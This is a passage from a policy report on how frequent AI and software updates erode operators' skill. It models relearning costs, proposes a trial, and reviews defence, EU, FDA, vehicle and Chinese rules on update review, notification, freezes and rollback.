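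The model probably overestimates operators' skill, for two reasons. It leaves out forgetting, and it assumes that people regain the same fraction of their missing skill in each period, even when little is missing. On the practice curves described earlier, the last improvements come more slowly than this.

### Small changes often, or large changes rarely

If the developer splits the same work into weekly updates that each remove 3%, twelve weeks of updates remove about as much as a single update that removes 30%.

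| | Weekly, 3% each | Every twelve weeks, 30% each |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill | 89% | 90% |
| Just after an update | 88% | 69% |
| Just before an update | 90% | 98% |

*Illustrative figures, with a time constant of four weeks.*

Once the cycle has settled, operators regain in each interval exactly what they lost to the update, so the average shortfall is *τdS*/*T*. The averages are almost equal because *d*/*T*, the amount of change per week, is nearly the same on both schedules. Splitting the work into smaller releases therefore hardly changes the average shortfall, but it does change how the shortfall is spread over time.

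The better schedule then depends on the standard the job requires. If the standard is 85%, operators with weekly updates never fall below it, while those with the large update do for about three weeks out of twelve. If the standard is 95%, operators with weekly updates never reach it, while the others meet it for the last four or five weeks of each cycle. By a strict standard, then, constant updates could prevent operators from becoming proficient, even though their average skill is about the same as that of operators with the large update.

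Managers can plan for a known low point. A hospital, for example, can install a large update in a quiet month and put extra staff on the wards. But a missile crew cannot choose when an attack comes, so a low point of 69% is a serious weakness for them.

### Where small changes lose their advantage

The model assumes that relearning starts as soon as the update arrives. This assumption fails when nobody notices the change, and small changes are the hardest to notice. In the earlier example, a change that affected one case in 200 took an average of ten working days to appear. If the developer splits that change equally across twelve weekly releases, each part affects one case in 2,400 and first appears after an average of 120 working days, or 24 weeks, by which time 24 more releases will have arrived.

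Operators have no reason to become more careful. Solomon and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse.

Emergency procedures that nobody practises are another exception. Operators don't regain the skill they lose with each update, so smaller, more frequent releases don't help. Four updates that each remove 30% of the remaining skill leave 24% of the original, and 48 weekly updates that each remove 3% leave 23%.

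Retraining also has fixed costs. Somebody has to revise the manual, check the simulator and brief the operators even if only one rule has changed. If each release costs *F* minutes of an operator's time whatever its size, and each week of development produces improvements that save her *g* minutes a week, the cost per week of a given interval is

*F/T + gT/2*

The first term is the briefing time. The second is the saving lost while finished improvements wait for the next release, on average for half the interval. The total is smallest when *T* = √(2*F*/*g*). With a two-hour briefing and a saving of one minute a week, that is about 15 weeks. Cutting the briefing to half an hour reduces the interval to about eight weeks. Developers who want to release more often therefore have good reason to shorten retraining.

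### When an update pays for itself

Operators can adapt to an update and still do worse overall because of the errors made while they adapt. In the earlier worked example of an updated AI adviser, the team got 98 of 100 cases right before the update, 90 just after it, and 99 once the user had relearned where the system failed.

Suppose the score rises in a straight line from 90 to 99 over *n* cases. The team then averages 94.5 correct decisions per hundred over those cases, 3.5 fewer than with the old version. After that, it makes one more correct decision per hundred than before the update. It needs another 3.5*n* cases to make up the loss, so the update produces a net gain only if the next one comes after more than 4.5*n* cases. If relearning takes 200 cases, the threshold is 900 cases, or nine working weeks at 20 cases a day.

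The team takes longer to break even if relearning slows as it proceeds, as in the skill model. With a time constant of four weeks, the team starts nine points below its eventual score and needs about 36 weeks to break even. If updates came every twelve weeks, the same user would relearn almost everything before each one, but the team would average only about 96, compared with 98 if the developer had not updated the system.

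The break-even interval depends on the size of the initial drop compared with the eventual gain. For a drop of *D* points and a gain of *G*, where *D* is larger than *G*, it is

*n(D + G) ÷ 2G*

Halving the drop from eight points to four shortens the interval from 4.5*n* to 2.5*n*, as does doubling the gain to two points. A developer who struggles to improve accuracy further may find it easier to make the update more compatible.

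This calculation leaves out several things that could favour the update. It counts the new version's gain only until the next release, although later versions may keep it. It also assumes that the old version would have gone on scoring 98. If changed conditions would have brought that score below 90, the update improves results from the first day. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious.

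### Why an expert may refuse a better system

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) describes conditions under which refusing an update is rational. In its model, one person chooses between technologies and becomes more productive with use. Each technology limits how productive the person can become, so they can keep improving only by switching to better ones. Each switch temporarily reduces their expertise, and larger technological leaps reduce it more. Someone may become so skilled at one technology that they never switch again. A less skilled person has less expertise to lose, so they may switch repeatedly and can eventually overtake the expert.

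In a hypothetical example, an expert handles 100 cases a day on the old system, the most it allows. The new system allows 120, but she would start at 75. A novice who handles 60 on the old system would start at 65 on the new one, and so would gain from the first day. If the expert approaches the new maximum with a time constant of four weeks, she passes her old rate after about three weeks but needs nearly eight to make up the work she has lost. If she expects to change jobs in six weeks, or expects another replacement by then that will set her back again, she is right to refuse the new system.

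The 1995 paper sets out the learning in more detail. Output is highest when the worker's decision *z* matches a target *y*:

*output = A[1 − (y − z)²]*

The target varies from one run to the next around an average that the worker does not know. Each run gives the worker one more observation, which improves their estimate of that average. Jovanovic and Nyarko argue that nobody can simply tell the worker the average, because a manual can explain some features of a technology but others depend on the particular workplace and have to be learned on the job.

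These assumptions fit most operators less well than they fit an office worker who can choose their own software. The worker in the model knows what kind of thing they have to learn, finds out the target after every run, and loses only output when they get it wrong. For a doctor, feedback is often slower and mistakes are often more harmful. The person in the 1996 model also decides when to switch, whereas an employer or developer usually decides for an operator.

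Silent updates reverse one of the model's conclusions. An expert who knows about an update can set old cases aside, but a worker who learns by averaging past cases and does not know that the target has moved will keep including them. After 1,000 cases on the old version, the worker needs another 1,000 to move the estimate halfway to the new target, while a newcomer with 20 old cases needs only 20. Real experts would presumably become suspicious sooner, but the arithmetic shows why long experience can slow someone down when a change is hidden.

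*High Costs and Small Benefits*, a study of 65 people by Vitale, Mcgrenere and colleagues, provides some evidence of the behaviour the model describes. It found that users delay major operating-system upgrades, but the delay alone does not confirm that they are protecting their expertise.

### A trial that would measure the limit

The trial outlined at the beginning, in which groups receive the same changes at different intervals, would suit a simulator because researchers can plant failures there safely. They might prepare 24 changes and, for each one, count the cases that the system handled correctly before the change but gets wrong after it. They could then train all the operators to the same standard and assign them to the groups at random.

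| Group | Changes in each release | Weeks in which releases arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly | 1 | 1, 3, 5 and so on to 47 |
| Every twelve weeks | 6 | 6, 18, 30, 42 |
| Every 24 weeks | 12 | 12, 36 |
| No updates | 0 | None |

*A possible 48-week schedule.*

Each batch arrives on the average date of its changes, so the three updated groups have the same average time to practise a change. No change may reverse an earlier one, because operators who received both in one batch would avoid something that the fortnightly group had to learn and unlearn.

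The main outcome would be the share of planted failures that operators catch. Some of these failures should occur in procedures that operators hardly ever use, where the model predicts that the size of a release makes no difference. The failures must be rare enough that operators don't come to expect them, so the trial needs many operators. Researchers need about 290 planted failures per group to have the customary 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 70%. Each operator would meet twelve, at a rate of one every four weeks. If every response were independent, 24 operators per group would be enough, but responses from the same person tend to be similar. A modest correlation of 0.1 between them raises the number to about 50 per group, or 200 people in all.

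Half the operators in each group could receive release notes, to test whether small changes do the most harm when nobody announces them. Operators who share a control room would have to be in the same group, since they would warn each other.

The trial needs to run for most of a year. According to *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on experiments with new software features, effects measured over a few weeks or months can grow or shrink as users learn. In the skill model, operators whose system changes every two weeks take about four updates to settle at their long-run level, and those on a 24-week schedule would have had only two updates by the end of the trial.

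If the fortnightly group caught as many failures as the others, developers could release updates as often as they liked, provided they limited the total amount of change. To find out how much change is too much, researchers would need a second trial that kept each update the same size and shortened the interval from group to group, until operators no longer caught failures as often as their job requires.

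## What rules and practices keep operators in step with updates?

Regulators have no such trial to go by, so they have had to judge for themselves which updates matter. Almost none limit how often a system may change, but they require a review, a test or a notice whenever certain kinds of change occur.

### Testing with users, and a missing definition

The National Academies committee called for user tests before each update, particularly one that changes how people interact with the system, because it considered it unwise to let users discover problems during real operations. As one example, it cited a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that were discovered only in the field.

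The committee also wanted developers to ask users for feedback after updates and to track each change for unintended effects on people's work. Users would record odd behaviour in a shared log. The committee proposed a maintenance workforce for AI, like the one that looks after aircraft. This workforce would decide when to retrain a model and would coordinate with testers. These recommendations to the Air Force are not binding.

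They also depend on what counts as a "meaningful" software change, which the committee left undefined. Four years later, nobody appears to have supplied a definition that testers could apply across different systems. The compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues and the network analysis of Gaspar, Carney and colleagues both measure the size of a change, but neither includes a threshold above which people must test again. Aviation comes closest, because its differences-training levels grade a change by what the pilot has to learn.

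A change could count as meaningful if it alters the operator's correct response in some situation they may face. The new battery reset on the British trains would qualify, unlike a recoloured menu. But almost every retrained AI model would also qualify, since it nearly always gets some cases wrong that the previous version got right. Testers would still have to decide how many such cases, and how serious, should trigger a test.

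### Which updates need a new review?

Lawmakers have written thresholds of their own, mostly in terms of what happens to the product.

| Rules | What they cover | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | Algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures that differ substantially from those approved |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants | A change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or a change of purpose |
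| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules | Medical devices | A change outside an agreed plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Road vehicles | An update that affects a system the authorities have approved |
| Chinese vehicle rules | Road vehicles | An update that changes approved technical parameters |

#### Autonomous weapons

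The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. A substantially different version must pass both reviews.

At the second review, officials verify that the training, procedures and controls allow operators to exercise appropriate judgement, and that trained operators can readily understand the system. On paper, this protects operators' understanding more directly than any other rule in the table. The protection is weaker between reviews. Developers must retest a weapon after later changes, but the stated aim is to make sure that critical safety features still work. The armed services must review training "periodically", which need not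 mean after every update. An update that stays within the approved scope could therefore move a weapon's error boundary, pass its tests and reach a crew who have had no new training.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles with people on board against sudden attacks, provided that the targets are objects and not people. A Patriot battery that defends a base against missiles would probably be exempt, but it would still have to meet the requirements for testing and operator training. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

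The directive does not apply to software outside weapon systems, so a new model in a planning tool does not trigger a review under it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition that would treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

These details come from the January 2023 version, and a revision may since have changed them. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September as the deadline. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the same order directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department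 would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted operators' judgement over the use of force.

Hegseth has already moved in the direction that worries the senator. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memo on weapons against drones, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and officials will grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. However, Hegseth counts a delivery as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely, and he lists training among the things they need.

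Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has also required a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That person checks the software but may not know what its operators have learned to expect from it.

#### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 divides duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it in their work. A provider must have a high-risk system assessed against a list of requirements, and reassessed after a "substantial modification".

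Human oversight is on that list. The Act requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected performance, resist relying on it too much, and stop it. An unplanned update that left them unable to do so would count as a substantial modification.

A provider can describe planned updates in the first assessment, and those changes then do not count as substantial modifications. The provider must list them in the instructions for use, but nobody has to check that overseers understand them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That duty does not explicitly cover updates, but a deployer would find it hard to argue that someone trained only on a version replaced two years ago has the necessary training.

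None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers first set them for August 2026 and August 2027. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act itself lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products covered by other EU safety laws. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to avoid large updates. The Act excludes military systems and largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own laws.

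#### Medical devices

American manufacturers used to need a new FDA review for each significant change to a device, which worked poorly for AI models because developers expect to retrain them. In 2022, Congress changed the law to allow a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and their risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

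The plan mainly protects the product's performance. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will inform users and revise the labelling, but a doctor can receive a new label and keep her old habits. A plan that allows any update that makes a diagnostic model more accurate would allow the one in the earlier worked example, which improved the adviser but lowered the team's score. A manufacturer could prevent this by adding to the plan a minimum compatibility score or a test with doctors who know the old version, but the law requires neither.

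#### Cars

UN Regulation No. 156 applies in the EU, Japan and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States. If an update affects an approved system, such as the steering, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority. Before an over-the-air update, the manufacturer must tell the car's user the update's purpose and which functions it changes. Afterwards, it must say whether the installation worked and point out any changes to the manual. These rules prohibit silent updates that surprise drivers, at least where a function changes, but they don't require anyone to check whether the driver understood the message.

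Another UN rule, Regulation No. 171, has covered driver-assistance systems since September 2024. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, and the manufacturer must publish free information about the system's limits. Monitoring attention gives some protection against an outdated mental model, since a driver who is watching the road may catch an unexpected error.

China went further in 2025. On 28 February the industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to file their over-the-air updates with the authorities, to test them fully before release and not to use them to hide defects. A month later, three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. On 16 April the ministry called in about 60 industry representatives. According to its public summary, it asked them for thorough testing, a clear statement of what each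 system can do, and an end to exaggerated advertising. According to press accounts, officials also told carmakers to stop trying out unfinished driver-assistance software on customers, to combine updates and release them less often, and to treat an emergency update as a recall.

If those accounts are right, China is the only one of these jurisdictions where officials have tried to limit how often updates are released. They seem to have been concerned more with the cars' reliability than with what drivers could learn. Combining updates would not necessarily help drivers, because in the skill model described earlier, average skill depends mainly on the total amount of change. Nobody appears to have measured whether Chinese drivers now understand their cars better.

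China's compulsory standard on vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, took effect for newly approved models in January 2026. Models approved earlier have until 2028 to comply. The standard resembles the UN regulation. It sets rules for installing updates safely and informing users, but does not limit the number of updates.

### Telling, showing and teaching

Release notes are the cheapest way to keep operators informed, but researchers have hardly tested them. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek and others, which found that a simple notice that a model had changed could help restore trust after a failure. That is welcome if the update fixed the failure, but users can't tell from the notice alone whether it did.

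An update note written to support oversight would list the cases in which operators should now respond differently. The train drivers would have needed only one line, saying that a battery reset no longer clears the lock-out after the update. When an AI model is retrained, the developer may not know which cases to list.

The evidence for demonstrations is stronger. In the grid experiment by Solomon and colleagues, participants who watched both versions of the agent on the board where the versions' scores differed most finished with agents that scored 9.77 on average. Those who watched both versions on a randomly chosen board finished with 9.02, and the control group, who received only a notice, finished with 8.11. The control group could not refuse an update, so its low score does not prove that notices are useless. The difference between the two demonstration groups is more convincing because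 both could refuse, and it suggests that developers need to choose their examples carefully.

The participants then decided whether to let the agent play for their bonus or to play themselves. In the group that had seen the most revealing boards, the people who trusted the agent had better agents than the people who didn't. This was not true in the other groups. The result is a small sign of calibrated trust, which a count of satisfied users would not show. But the study used online volunteers and a simple game, and the researchers warn that experts in high-stakes work may behave differently.

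The US Army has started to build training into its software. Deegan (2025), in *Adaptive Edge*, describes an Army software centre that adds prompts, tool tips, pop-ups and interactive walkthroughs to some of its systems, so that soldiers learn a new version while they use it. The centre tests software with units in the field before release. It has also placed software readiness officers with every division and corps to install patches and pass soldiers' complaints to developers. John Fry, who leads the team, wants developers to think about training as early as possible.

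This deals with a real problem, because instructors cannot rewrite a course every few weeks. But Deegan gives no measurements, and the field trials he describes check configuration and links with other systems, not what soldiers understand. The closest thing to a test is the experiment with Blur, whose on-screen hints soon led people to adopt typed commands, but those commands were a faster way to do something they did constantly.

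A pop-up appears when the operator uses an updated function. This can work well for showing where a button has moved, but operators would first see instructions for a new emergency procedure during an emergency. A pop-up also cannot help with a change in the system's behaviour unless the developer knows when to display it. A unit would have to use drills to cover emergency procedures and changes in system behaviour.

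### Controlling when an update arrives

No experiment found so far has tested whether staged release helps operators to oversee a system. Its drawback is that two versions run side by side, as they did on the British trains. An organisation can reduce this problem by updating a whole control room or crew at once instead of picking individuals at random. People who work together then share a version and can warn each other about it. The first group to receive the update in effect tests it for everyone else, so someone should ask its members what surprised them, as well as watch the fault reports.

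A freeze stops all updates before a critical operation. Online retailers commonly freeze their software before the Christmas rush, mainly to avoid a breakdown. Freezes meant to protect operators' skill are also untested, but the skill model can be used to estimate roughly how long they would have to last. An operator at full skill who loses 30% to an update, and relearns with a time constant of four weeks, needs about seven weeks to get back to 95%. After a 10% loss she needs about three. If she practises only one day a week, recovering from the 30% loss takes 36 weeks.

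A freeze of a few days before a deployment would therefore prevent breakdowns but do little for proficiency, and it helps only if the crew practises during it. The postponed updates tend to arrive together when the freeze ends, so a commander should not plan another critical operation for the following week. If the system depends on an AI model that a supplier runs, the organisation must also have pinned the model's version, or the most important part of the system could still change during the freeze.

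### Refusing and reversing an update

The right to refuse an update protects operators who know they are not ready for it. The nearest thing to a test of this right is again the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, in which people who watched a harmful update on the familiar board accepted it more than half the time. Consent does little to protect people who have seen misleading evidence, and a driver who gets a one-paragraph notice on a car's screen has seen hardly any evidence. Refusals also increase the number of versions in use. In a control room or a gun crew, whoever is responsible for the whole team should decide.

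Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a guide for the US defence department's AI projects, tells teams to set up procedures for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways or rolling it back to an earlier version. It also tells them to watch for loss of skill among users and to keep user training up to date, which few of the binding rules do. The UN regulation covers rollback more narrowly. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. The regulation doesn't give drivers a right to return to the previous version because they can't get used to an update that installed correctly.

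Nobody seems to have tested how operators cope with a rollback. A rollback works best within days of the update, before operators have adapted to the new version and while someone still remembers why the old one behaved as it did. The organisation also has to notice the problem in that time, but the errors that matter most for oversight take the longest to appear.

### Fixing faults without waiting

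All of these practices take time, during which known faults stay unfixed and security holes stay open. One such fault, at a wind farm, worsened the power cut of August 2019. If a hospital spends a month testing every patch with its nurses, attackers have an extra month to exploit the holes those patches would close. For systems that face an enemy or a hacker, this is a serious argument against any general rule for less frequent updates.

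Developers can solve much of this problem by separating urgent fixes from changes in system behaviour. A patch that closes a security hole without changing how the system responds does not erode operators' skills, so developers could install one every day. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, manufacturers of connected products will have to supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. Similarly, the FDA normally requires no new submission for a change that only strengthens a medical device's cybersecurity.

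Other fixes are harder to separate from changes in what operators must do. Version 3.27 of the train software was a safety measure that worked by changing what a familiar action did. When an urgent fix alters the right response, the developer has to release it quickly and tell operators about that one change at the same time. The developer should not bundle it with improvements that could have waited.

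AI models are the most difficult case because retraining one to fix a dangerous error may introduce errors in unrelated cases. Compatible retraining reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Sometimes the developer can leave the model unchanged and restrict its use with a temporary rule. If a hospital's model started to fail on elderly patients, the developer could withhold its predictions for everyone over 75 the same day and tell the doctors. The doctors would have one simple change to learn, and the developer could test the retrained model with some of them before replacing the old one.
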